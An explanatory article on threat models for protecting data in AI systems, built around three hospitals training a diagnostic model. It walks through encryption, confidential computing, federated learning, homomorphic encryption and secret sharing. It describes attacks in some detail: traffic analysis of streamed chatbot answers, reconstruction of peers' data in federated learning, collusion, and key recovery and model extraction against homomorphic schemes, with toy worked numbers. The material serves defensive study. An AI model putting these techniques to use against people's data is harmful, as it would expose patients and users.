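# Which adversaries confidential computing, encryption and federated learning protect AI data against

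## What is a threat model, and who might be after the data in an AI system?

Confidential computing, encryption and federated learning are techniques for keeping data private while organisations build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They protect against different people, though regulators and vendors often group them under one label, privacy-enhancing technologies. Encrypting a hospital's patient records, for example, protects them from a thief who steals the disks, but not from the hospital's database administrator, who has the key. Judging any of these techniques therefore requires a threat model, which is a statement of whom the data needs protecting from.

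Encryption turns data into ciphertext that only someone with the key can read. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, but homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on the ciphertext and return a result that only the key holder can decrypt.

Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, an area of processor and memory that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the server operator's. Customers no longer need to trust the operator's system software, but they do need to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

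In federated learning, each participant keeps its own records, trains a copy of the model locally, and sends only the changes, called model updates, to a server that combines them. The updates can still reveal information about the records, and *Federated Learning* (2025), a report by the Spanish (AEPD) and EU data protection authorities, warns against assuming that the updates are anonymous.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a good diagnostic model alone. They train one together by federated learning and rent servers from a cloud operator, which runs the machines and controls their system software and premises. One rented server combines the hospitals' model updates, and others run the finished model. Clinics pay the hospitals to use the model, sending in scans and getting back a suggested diagnosis.

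### What a threat model contains

The Internet's standards body has long required designers of network protocols to document what they are defending against. Its guide to doing so, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have against a resource. According to the guide, a threat model is used to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope, since a determined and well-funded attacker can get into nearly any system.

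For data in AI systems the statement has to answer four questions. Which asset needs protection? Who is the adversary? What can that adversary do? And whom does the data's owner have to trust for the protection to hold? (Security engineers also use "threat modelling" for the activity of reviewing a design, and Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has four other questions for that, beginning with what the team is working on and what can go wrong.)

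A threat model's assumptions about trust are the easiest part to overlook. In the standard Internet threat model that Rescorla and Korver describe, the attacker controls almost everything between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge any message, but the two computers themselves are assumed to be uncompromised. This model suits a shopper with a laptop and a shop with its own server, but it suits the hospitals badly because one of their two computers belongs to the cloud operator.

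*Cerium* (2025), which describes a system for running AI models on homomorphically encrypted queries, gives a more recent threat model. The asset is the user's query and every value that the server derives from it. The adversary is the company that holds the model and runs the server, and the user need not trust any of its hardware or software. The threat model excludes the length of the input, the amount of text that the model generates and the identity of the model, all of which the server can observe. It also excludes a server that returns wrong answers and a user who copies the model by studying its output. A clinic told only that its queries were "encrypted" would not know what the system protects or which risks it leaves out.

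### The data worth protecting

The hospitals' project contains four kinds of asset, which do not all have the same owner. The training records are the hospitals' patient files. The prompts and answers, here scans and diagnoses, concern the clinics' patients. For chatbots and other language models, *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) sets the demanding standard that only the client can read the prompt and the response, from end to end.

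Model updates are less obviously sensitive because they are long lists of numbers, but those numbers are computed from the underlying records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes scenarios in which someone who knows the previous model and one participant's update can infer a training example. The last kind of data is the model weights, the final numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The three hospitals are selling these weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts the leak of a model's weights or architecture as a privacy compromise, along with the leak of its training data.

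Each asset passes through three states. A scan is at rest while it sits on a disk, in transit while it crosses a network, and in use while it is in a computer's memory and the model is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud operator can still read the memory of its customers' ordinary virtual machines (the software-defined computers that share a physical server) without restriction. Most of the disagreement about these techniques is therefore about data in use.

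An adversary may also have a goal other than reading the data. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which fails when the wrong person reads a scan, from integrity, which fails when someone alters the scan or tampers with the model, and availability, which fails when the clinics cannot get a diagnosis. Confidential computing, encryption and federated learning mainly protect confidentiality. Confidential computing also protects the integrity of running code, while the encrypted inference in *Cerium* does not by itself show that the server computed the right answer. Availability mostly depends on whoever owns the machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* concedes that an infrastructure operator can still shut down a protected workload or refuse to run it.

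A failure of integrity can cause a failure of confidentiality. If an attacker replaces the hospitals' program with an altered one before it starts, the altered program can send the scans out, as ANSSI warns.

### The adversaries

Ten kinds of adversary could plausibly take an interest in the hospitals' project or one like it.

- A network eavesdropper reads traffic between the hospitals, the cloud and the clinics. Barnes, in a document for the Internet Architecture Board, takes as a model an idealised observer who can do this undetected at the scale of the whole Internet.
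- Another tenant is a customer whose virtual machine happens to run on the same physical server. This customer has no access to the hospitals' memory but may learn something through a side channel, a leak through timing or memory access patterns instead of through the data itself.
- An insider has legitimate privileged access. In January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), a jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages on the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. These were design documents and not personal data, but an engineer with similar access to patient records could take those.
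- The cloud operator, acting as a company and not through one rogue employee, could copy the contents of memory while the model is processing a scan.
- A physical attacker has hands on the machine, like a technician who attaches a probe to the wiring between processor and memory.
- The chip maker, or someone in its supply chain, might keep a copy of the secret keys inside each processor, on which all of confidential computing rests.
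- The AI provider receives the prompts. Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported the worry of the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose team had shared unpublished findings about a family of enzymes with Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI had discovered the enzymes, Mestre raised the possibility that the company had trained later models on the team's work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained its model Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.
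- A fellow participant in federated learning sees the shared model change from round to round. Wilson, in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, showed that one participant can use this to reconstruct images belonging to the others.
- A user of the finished model, such as a clinic with a paid account, can send query after query and look for traces of the training patients in the answers.
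- A state with legal power over any of these can order them to act for it, for instance by compelling the cloud operator to hand over a customer's data. ANSSI puts attackers who can coerce suppliers in the same class as the chip maker.

A person can move from one of these positions to another. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* defines the adversary at the server as anyone with full administrative access to it, whether by design or by breaking in. An external attacker who steals an administrator's password therefore has the administrator's powers, and a tenant who escapes from a virtual machine may gain them too. So a hospital that fully trusts its cloud operator may still want protection against the operator, because the same protection works against someone who breaks into the operator's systems.

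However, protection against an adversary in one position does not carry over to adversaries in the others. The same paper gives the example of a system with strong guarantees against the analysts who receive the trained model but none against the server that trained it.

### Honest-but-curious, malicious and colluding parties

Threat models also differ in how far they expect an adversary to go. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party departs from the protocol whenever that helps. If the hospitals' combining server is honest-but-curious, it adds up the updates correctly but keeps a copy of each to study. It can do this because the server in basic federated learning receives every participant's individual update, as NIST explains in a blog post. A malicious server could also send hospital C a different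 model from the one it sends the others, and a malicious hospital could submit false updates that teach the model to miss a disease.

"Honest" is a technical word here and offers little comfort. The participant in Wilson's attack was honest-but-curious and broke no rule of the protocol.

NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* says that it is often very hard to tell which assumption is realistic, and that a wrong choice can put an under-defended system into service. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, who were interviewed for it, add that the field has no formal model that can express the various assumptions, which makes it hard to compare defences. For the hospitals, honest-but-curious looks like a fair description of partners with contracts and reputations to lose. It no longer fits once an external attacker takes over a partner's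 computer, because those contracts don't bind the attacker.

Many adversaries fall between these two, and a good threat model lists an attacker's powers one by one. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), tells organisations to consider separately an attacker who sees gradients (from which updates are computed), one who follows the model's changes over time, one who sees a single participant's update and one who manipulates the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an adversary who can watch everything on the server but not influence it, and who fully controls up to some fraction of the participants. Any guarantee against this adversary holds up to that fraction and may weaken if the adversary controls more participants.

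That last adversary involves collusion, in which two or more parties pool what they see or control. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) distinguishes collusion between the server and some participants from collusion among participants alone. Both matter because many protocols protect a secret by splitting it between parties, who can recover it if they combine their pieces.

Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates but no single update, makes the point with simple arithmetic. Write the three hospitals' updates as u_A, u_B and u_C, and their sum as S. If A and B give their updates to the server, it can compute

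u_C = S − u_A − u_B

and the protocol has protected nothing. Say that for one of the model's numbers the updates are +0.30, −0.10 and +0.25. The sum is +0.45, and taking away A's and B's contributions leaves exactly C's +0.25. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) acknowledges that no practical scheme of this kind can prevent the subtraction, but sets aside the case in which everyone except one participant colludes as hardly realistic, given how many participants there are and how widely they are spread. With thousands of phones that is reasonable. With three hospitals, "everyone except one" means two hospitals.

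Hospitals A and B may be able to recover hospital C's model without the server's help. In federated averaging, the usual method, every participant receives the combined model, which is an average of the participants' models weighted by how many records each one has. If A and B know how many records C has, they can subtract their own weighted models from the average and work out C's. Hospital A alone can work out the combined contribution of B and C, but not how it divides between them.

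Collusion can defeat both encryption and confidential computing. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier design in which all participants share one secret key and the server works only on encrypted updates. A single participant who gives the server that key exposes everyone's updates. In confidential computing, according to ANSSI, customers can avoid trusting the cloud operator only if they assume that the operator does not collude with the chip's manufacturer.

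### Who could harm whom in the hospitals' project

NVIDIA describes mutual distrust among the owner of a model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the machines. The hospitals' case is more complicated because the hospitals own both the model and the training records, while the clinics bring their own data. To the clinics, the hospitals are the AI provider. The cloud operator is also at risk, since it runs code that strangers wrote. Patients can be harmed in most of these relationships but have no say in the threat model, because the hospitals decide whom to trust on their behalf.

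| Who | Could harm | By |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | The other two and their patients | Reconstructing records from the shared model, or sending false updates |
| Cloud operator | Hospitals, clinics and patients | Reading updates, weights and scans in memory, or stopping the service |
| Hospitals, as AI provider | Clinics and their patients | Keeping the scans that clinics send and using them for other purposes |
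| A clinic | Hospitals and their patients | Copying the model through its answers, or working out who was in the training data |
| Hospitals, as cloud customers | Cloud operator and its other tenants | Running code that breaks out of its virtual machine |
| Chip maker, or a state that can compel it | Everyone who relies on the chip | Using or handing over the keys inside the hardware |

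## Whom does encrypting stored and transmitted data keep out?

The hospitals' cloud operator almost certainly encrypts its disks and network connections already, since the large operators do so by default. This encryption keeps out disk thieves and network eavesdroppers, but not the operator itself, whose servers decrypt each scan before the model processes it.

### Where an AI service holds plaintext

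Disk encryption in a cloud usually involves two keys. The storage system generates a random data key and encrypts every block with it before writing the block to disk. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a master key, which stays in a separate key management service. It stores only the wrapped key beside the data. When a server attaches the disk, the storage system sends the wrapped key to the key service, which checks that the request comes from an authorised account and returns the data key. The server then keeps the data key in memory and decrypts each block as programs read it.

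A thief who steals the disk gets only ciphertext and a wrapped key that is useless without the key service. But the running server decrypts files for any program with permission to open them, so someone who logs in with a stolen password can read the data.

For data in transit the standard protection is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe a TLS connection in three stages:

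1. The clinic's computer and the server agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, and the server usually proves its identity with a certificate.
2. The two computers agree on a secret key by public-key cryptography, which works even if others can read everything they send each other.
3. They encrypt the actual data with a fast symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts.

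TLS protects the scan only between the clinic's browser and the machine that first decrypts it, and the browser's padlock icon refers only to that connection. That machine is often not the one that runs the model, since many services end the TLS connection at a load balancer or at an outside company that handles their web traffic. The scan then travels, usually encrypted again, to the model's server, which decrypts it and holds it in memory while the model computes a diagnosis. If the service keeps logs, it writes the scan and the diagnosis to an encrypted disk, and an employee with permission to search the logs can read both.

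### Who holds the key

Anyone who can use the key can read the data, whether or not the data is theirs. The table compares four ways of managing the master key. "Insider" here means an employee of the cloud operator with privileged access.

| Arrangement | Disk thief | Insider | Operator | Court order served on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator holds the key | Kept out | Can read, with access to the key service or running servers | Can read | Yields plaintext |
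| Customer creates the key and uploads it (BYOK) | Kept out | Can read, with the same access | Can read | Yields plaintext, unless the customer has already withdrawn the key |
| Customer keeps the key outside the cloud | Kept out | Can read only data in use | Can read only data in use | Yields ciphertext for stored data, but may reach data in use |
| End-to-end encryption | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out, but sees sizes and times | Yields ciphertext, sizes and times |

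When the operator holds the key, a court that orders it to produce the hospitals' files will get them in readable form. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to comply with such orders for data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad.

Many operators also offer "bring your own key", or BYOK, in which the customer generates the master key and uploads it to the operator's key service. Despite the name, both sides have the key after the upload. The operator needs its copy because its storage system has to unwrap a data key whenever a server attaches a disk. Operators usually keep master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without letting anyone export it. This stops an employee from stealing the key, but the operator can still use it, since the operator runs the software that controls which requests the module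 accepts. The data key then goes into ordinary server memory, where the operator can read it along with the scans. According to ANSSI, customers who let cloud services, including key management services, process their data have to trust the operator's entire environment.

BYOK does let the hospitals make sure the key comes from a good source of randomness, keep a spare copy, and withdraw the key when they leave the operator. Withdrawing it should make the stored data unreadable, but the hospitals rely on the operator to delete its copy of the key. If a court order comes with a secrecy clause, they will not learn of it in time to withdraw the key.

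A stricter option keeps the master key outside the cloud, in the hospitals' own hardware or with another company. Whenever a server attaches a disk, the operator's key service forwards the wrapped data key to the hospitals' system, which unwraps it or refuses. If the operator is then ordered to hand over a disk that no server is using, it can produce only ciphertext. But while the model runs, the data key and the scans are in the operator's memory. A dishonest operator, or one under orders, can copy them from there, and the hospitals' records will contain only a legitimate request. One way to close this gap is confidential computing, which allows the key holder to release the key only to a protected environment whose code it has checked.

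End-to-end encryption encrypts data on the sender's device and decrypts it only on the recipient's. If the hospitals backed up their patient files this way, the operator would learn only how large the files are and when someone fetches them, though the hospitals would still have to trust the encryption software, which sometimes comes from the operator. An AI model cannot work on ordinary ciphertext, so a clinic that sends a scan to the model's server has to let the server decrypt it. Even if no other machine can decrypt the scan, the operator controls the server and can read the scan there, just as with TLS. The clinic could avoid this by running the model on its own machine, but then the hospitals would have to hand over the weights they are trying to sell.

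None of the four arrangements helps against a court order served on the hospitals themselves, or against hospital staff with access to the files.

### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

TLS does keep a network eavesdropper from reading a scan or a prompt. It does not hide how long a message is. In the ciphers that most connections use,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. This matters for chatbots because they usually stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model generates it. "Malignant" is three letters longer than "benign". If each word travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can tell the two apart by three bytes without decrypting anything. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of an AI assistant's responses and to infer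 the topic of 53 percent.

Grouping several tokens into one packet hides the length of single words. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, tested whether the overall pattern of packet sizes and arrival times still reveals a conversation's topic. Their adversary only listens, and could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about it, and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. The providers included OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI. For background traffic they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that providers could not answer repeated questions from a cache. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded sizes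 and timings, and tested them on 20 phrasings not used in training.

The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and the researchers report that random guessing scores about 50. The best classifier scored above 98 percent on 12 of the 28 models, according to the paper's detailed results, though its text gives the number as 17. Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84 percent, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78 percent, were among the hardest to attack.

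A given sensitive topic is far rarer in real traffic than in this experiment, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto a stream with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that, for 17 models, an attacker could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is less reliable than it sounds. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100 percent to 10.5 percent if the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations is enough to cause that drop, because it scales up to about 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of half a correct detection. So "no false alarms" probably means none in a test of a few thousand conversations, which is too small to show that an attacker could reliably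 pick out one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection conservatively. They also argue, reasonably, that a real attacker could do better by collecting more training data or by watching the same user over several conversations.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025 and published in November, after OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Their results for the 28 models predate those fixes. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, describes the main countermeasure. OpenAI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, now add an "obfuscation" field of random text, varying in length, to each piece of a streamed answer. Mistral added a "p" parameter that has a similar effect.

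Each countermeasure that McDonald and Bar Or measured helped only partly with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that proved unusually hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Hides sizes but not timing |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Worked much better on most other models tested |
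| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically doubles or triples the traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, which is more plausible than a score of 92.9 percent suggests. In the main experiment, the same model scored 93.4 percent without padding. At that level, an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations is projected to raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one. But Microsoft's judgement covers only one provider and the attack techniques of 2025.

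*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack that tries to recover the text of whole conversations. The attacker uses the same application as the victim, records the traffic from thousands of its own conversations, and finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model then writes text that fits both these examples and the victim's packet sizes. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on average. This is a loose measure of recovery, because an attempt counted as a success if the text was at least 50 percent similar in meaning to the original, but even a partly recovered medical consultation would often reveal the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues also examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full defences in only one, partly because most developers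 who build on someone else's model cannot change how it streams its output.

By September 2026 the evidence extended to teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. For ordinary conversations, they identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as code generation or mathematical reasoning, 76.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. But they ran open models on their own server, so these figures do not measure how well commercial providers' padding works. Their attacker also knew in advance every category that could occur.

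The hospitals can avoid most of this problem by sending each diagnosis as a single message, padded to a fixed length, because their clinics don't need to see it appear word by word.

### Recording now, decrypting later

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a message today can keep it until decryption becomes possible. The weak point is the second stage of TLS, in which the two computers agree on a key. In the classic method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the clinic's computer picks a secret number a and sends g^a, and the server picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Here g is a public number, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a large public prime. Each side can now compute the same value,

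(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab)

and derives the session key from it. The eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b but has no known practical way to work back to a or b. Most current connections use a version of this based on elliptic curves.

The two computers delete a and b afterwards, so stealing the server's long-term key later does not unlock old sessions. But g^a and g^b remain in the recording. Anyone who can recover a or b from them, for instance with a large quantum computer, can derive the key and read the whole session. Cryptographers generally consider symmetric ciphers safe against the known quantum attacks, as McDonald and Bar Or note, so a stolen encrypted disk is a smaller worry than a recorded TLS session, as long as nobody used the older public-key methods to protect the disk's key.

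A recording matters more the longer its data stays sensitive. Data sent in year t that must stay secret for L years is at risk if the attack becomes possible before year t + L. Details of a payment card that expires in 2029, sent in 2026, are at risk only if the attack becomes possible within three years. A scan of a ten-year-old with an inherited disease, sent the same year, may still matter to the patient in 2090, and patients cannot change a diagnosis as they would a password. Training data stays sensitive just as long, and a single recorded upload from one of the hospitals could contain thousands of patients' records, far more than the one person's questions in a recorded chat.

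The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in 2023 that such attacks could be "particularly devastating" for information that must stay secret for a long time. On 2 December 2026, it said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the key exchange that quantum computers could break with one based on different mathematics. It protects only the connections that use it, so each year of delay adds another year of recorded traffic that an adversary could later decrypt.

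### The warnings of December 2026

Until recently, the date of such an attack seemed to depend mainly on progress in quantum computing. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies have reported them to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public.

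The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have not named the affected algorithms or said whether exploiting the weaknesses takes a quantum computer. If an ordinary computer is enough, someone could read old recordings much sooner than most organisations have planned for. The companies do say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, such as those used in TLS, but neither company has confirmed it. The findings are unrelated to Anthropic's November 2026 papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the NIST standards.

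Outsiders cannot check any of this, but two governments have backed the main claim. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that US agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and "valid" and confirmed that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

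*President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) summarises a June 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to move high-value assets to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. The British timetable sets deadlines of 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic, who know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. An organisation with long-lived secrets might reasonably give more weight to that date than to the official deadlines.

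The NSA addressed its advice of 2 December to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include inventorying all cryptography in use, writing post-quantum requirements into purchases, and making sure systems can swap one algorithm for another. Being able to swap algorithms would help even if a post-quantum standard later turned out to be weak.

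The hospitals can more easily act on the advice the NCSC gave a day later, which is to adopt its post-quantum settings for TLS now and find out what their cloud provider plans to do. Whitehouse said that 70 percent of internet traffic in the UK already has post-quantum protection, so the hospitals may find that their operator supports it and only their own older equipment does not. The bulk uploads of patient records should move to post-quantum encryption first, though no upgrade will protect earlier uploads that someone has already recorded.

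## Whom does computing on encrypted data keep out?

In every arrangement described so far, the server must decrypt a clinic's scan before the model can work on it. Homomorphic encryption removes that step, because the server runs the model on the ciphertext and the key never leaves the clinic's computer. The cloud operator cannot read the scan, and neither can an insider, a technician with a probe, the maker of the server's chips or a state that gives any of them orders. The clinic still has to trust its own computer, its encryption software and the mathematics behind the encryption.

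A related technique, secure multi-party computation, splits the scan between several servers so that no server can read it alone. Both techniques protect the clinic's data better than they protect the hospitals' model, and neither by itself guarantees a correct diagnosis.

### Adding numbers without reading them

Most homomorphic schemes rely on the learning-with-errors problem. A computer can easily solve a set of linear equations, but nobody knows a fast way to solve a large set in which every equation is off by a small random amount.

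A toy version needs only three-digit numbers. The clinic's secret key is s = 7. To encrypt a digit m, the clinic picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a·s + e + 100m mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the clinic computes b − a·s, which leaves 100m + e, and rounds to the nearest hundred. This works as long as the error stays below 50.

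1. To encrypt 2, the clinic picks a = 41 and e = 3. Then b = 287 + 3 + 200 = 490, and the ciphertext is (41, 490).
2. To encrypt 5, it picks a = 90 and e = −2. Then b = 630 − 2 + 500 = 1128, which becomes 128, and the ciphertext is (90, 128).
3. The server adds the two pairs and gets (131, 618).
4. The clinic computes 618 − 7 × 131 = 618 − 917 = −299, which is 701 mod 1000. It rounds this to 700 and reads off 7.

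The server has added 2 and 5 without learning either number or their sum. The final 1 in 701 is the sum of the two errors.

The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows, such as one of the model's weights. Tripling (41, 490) gives (123, 470), which decrypts to 609, or 6 after rounding. The error also triples, from 3 to 9. With addition and this kind of multiplication, the server can compute weighted sums, which make up much of a neural network. It can also multiply two encrypted numbers by each other, but this takes more work and some extra key material from the clinic.

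Anyone can break the toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys. Machine learning mostly uses a much larger scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of CKKS to a language model. In that version, the key is a list of 65,536 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and one ciphertext holds tens of thousands of values.

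CKKS can only add, multiply and shift values around, so the server has to approximate everything else with polynomials. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, give the example of the exponential function, which language models use constantly:

e^x ≈ (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k)

With k = 7, the server needs seven squarings, and for x = 1 it gets 2.708 instead of 2.718. But a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it by a procedure called bootstrapping, which is often the slowest part of the computation.

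The server cannot choose its next step based on values it cannot read, so it performs the same operations whatever the scan shows. Its timing and memory accesses therefore reveal nothing about the scan's contents, though the server still sees how much data the clinic sends and when.

### What a malicious server can do to the answer

A malicious server can change the result without reading it. If it adds 100 to the second number in (131, 618), the clinic receives (131, 718), computes 718 − 917 = −199, which is 801 modulo 1000, and reads off 8 instead of 7. The altered ciphertext looks normal. A server could also raise the score for "benign" on every scan, or save money by running a smaller model than the one the clinic paid for. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a server computed the right function, but homomorphic encryption does not include them, and they add to an already heavy computational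 load.

Tampering can also expose the hospitals' model. In the simplest setup, the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the cloud operator can copy them. The hospitals can prevent this with multi-key encryption. The clinic encrypts its scan under its own key, the hospitals encrypt the weights under theirs, and the server computes a result that can be decrypted only with both keys. The hospitals contribute a partial decryption, which reveals nothing to them, and the clinic completes it.

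Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes a simple attack on this arrangement. The server returns the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted diagnosis. The hospitals cannot tell the difference, so they contribute their partial decryptions as usual, and the clinic ends up with the weights. A cloud operator working with one dishonest clinic could steal the whole model this way, repeating the attack if the weights fill several ciphertexts.

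Their remedy works because a ciphertext can hold many values. The hospitals hide random test inputs among the clinic's data, in positions the server does not know. Before they help decrypt the rest of the result, the clinic must show that it contains the right answers for the test inputs. For a small model of about 32,000 parameters, the tests took up 0.2 percent of the capacity. They should catch a server that replaces the entire result with weights. But a server that inserts a single weight in one position would usually miss the hidden tests, so an attacker might still extract some of the model over time.

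### When a decrypted answer gives away the key

A clinic normally keeps its decrypted results to itself. Suppose it instead pastes the raw number 701 into a report that the cloud operator can read. The operator still has the ciphertext (131, 618) and knows how decryption works, so it can write down

618 − 131s = 701 mod 1000

Rearranging gives 131s = 917 mod 1000, and the only solution is s = 7. The operator can now read every scan the clinic has encrypted with this key. If the clinic had published only the rounded answer, 7, the operator would know that 618 − 131s equals 700 plus some unknown error. With a full-sized key, it would again have to solve the learning-with-errors problem to find s.

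CKKS is exposed to this attack because decryption leaves the error in the message instead of rounding it away. The scheme treats the error like the small inaccuracies in ordinary computer arithmetic. The full raw result of one computation can supply 65,536 equations, as many as the key has unknowns. The cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio pointed out this weakness in 2021 and recovered keys from several widely used CKKS libraries.

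Those libraries met the usual definition of security, IND-CPA. Under this definition, an attacker who can obtain encryptions of any messages it chooses still cannot tell which of two messages a given ciphertext encrypts. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, which basic CKKS does not meet. It assumes that the attacker also sees the decrypted results of computations on those messages.

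The standard fix is for the clinic to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. If it publishes 724 instead of 701, the answer still rounds to 7, but an operator who solves the equation gets the wrong value, s = 274. In a real scheme, the added noise has to be far larger than the error it hides. This reduces precision, so the clinic has to choose larger parameters from the start. Schemes that round the error away are safer, but only if they practically never give a wrong answer, because an attacker can infer from a wrong answer that the error was unusually large.

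IND-CPA-D also assumes that the server does the computation it was supposed to do. A malicious server could instead send the clinic a made-up ciphertext, such as (100, 0). The clinic would compute −700, which wraps around to 300, and read off 3. If the server learns that result, it can conclude that the last digit of the key is 7, and it can find the other two digits by sending (10, 0) and (1, 0). Rounding does not prevent this. Comparable attacks exist against full-sized schemes, so a clinic that does not trust its server to follow the protocol should not let the server see any decrypted answers or observe how the clinic reacts to them.

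### Splitting the data between several servers

Secure multi-party computation can work without a single key that an attacker could steal. In the simplest form, the clinic splits each number into random shares. To share the number 5 between two servers, it might send 612 to the first and 393 to the second, which add up to 1,005, or 5 mod 1,000. Each share alone fits every possible secret equally well, so no amount of computing power can extract the 5 from it.

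To multiply the secret by a weight of 3, each server triples its own share. The first gets 836 and the second 179, and the clinic adds these to get 1,015, or 15. Multiplying two secret numbers x and y is harder, because each server has only part of both. The usual method gives the servers, in advance, shares of two random numbers u and v and of their product uv. The servers then reveal x − u and y − v to each other, which are harmless because u and v are random, and use the identity

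xy = uv + (x − u)·v + (y − v)·u + (x − u)(y − v)

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side from what it has, but the servers have to exchange messages for every layer of multiplications. A language model has a great many of these layers, and Lim and colleagues consider the communication a serious obstacle to running larger models this way.

All of this depends on the servers not colluding. Two servers that pool their shares can recover the scan by adding them together, without breaking any cryptography or leaving a trace that the clinic could find. Renting both from the same cloud operator would therefore be pointless. Using two competing operators is safer, because a rogue employee or a burglar at one of them gets only random numbers. If both are in the same country, though, a court there could order each to hand over its share. Some protocols use more servers and stay secure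 as long as no more than a fixed number collude.

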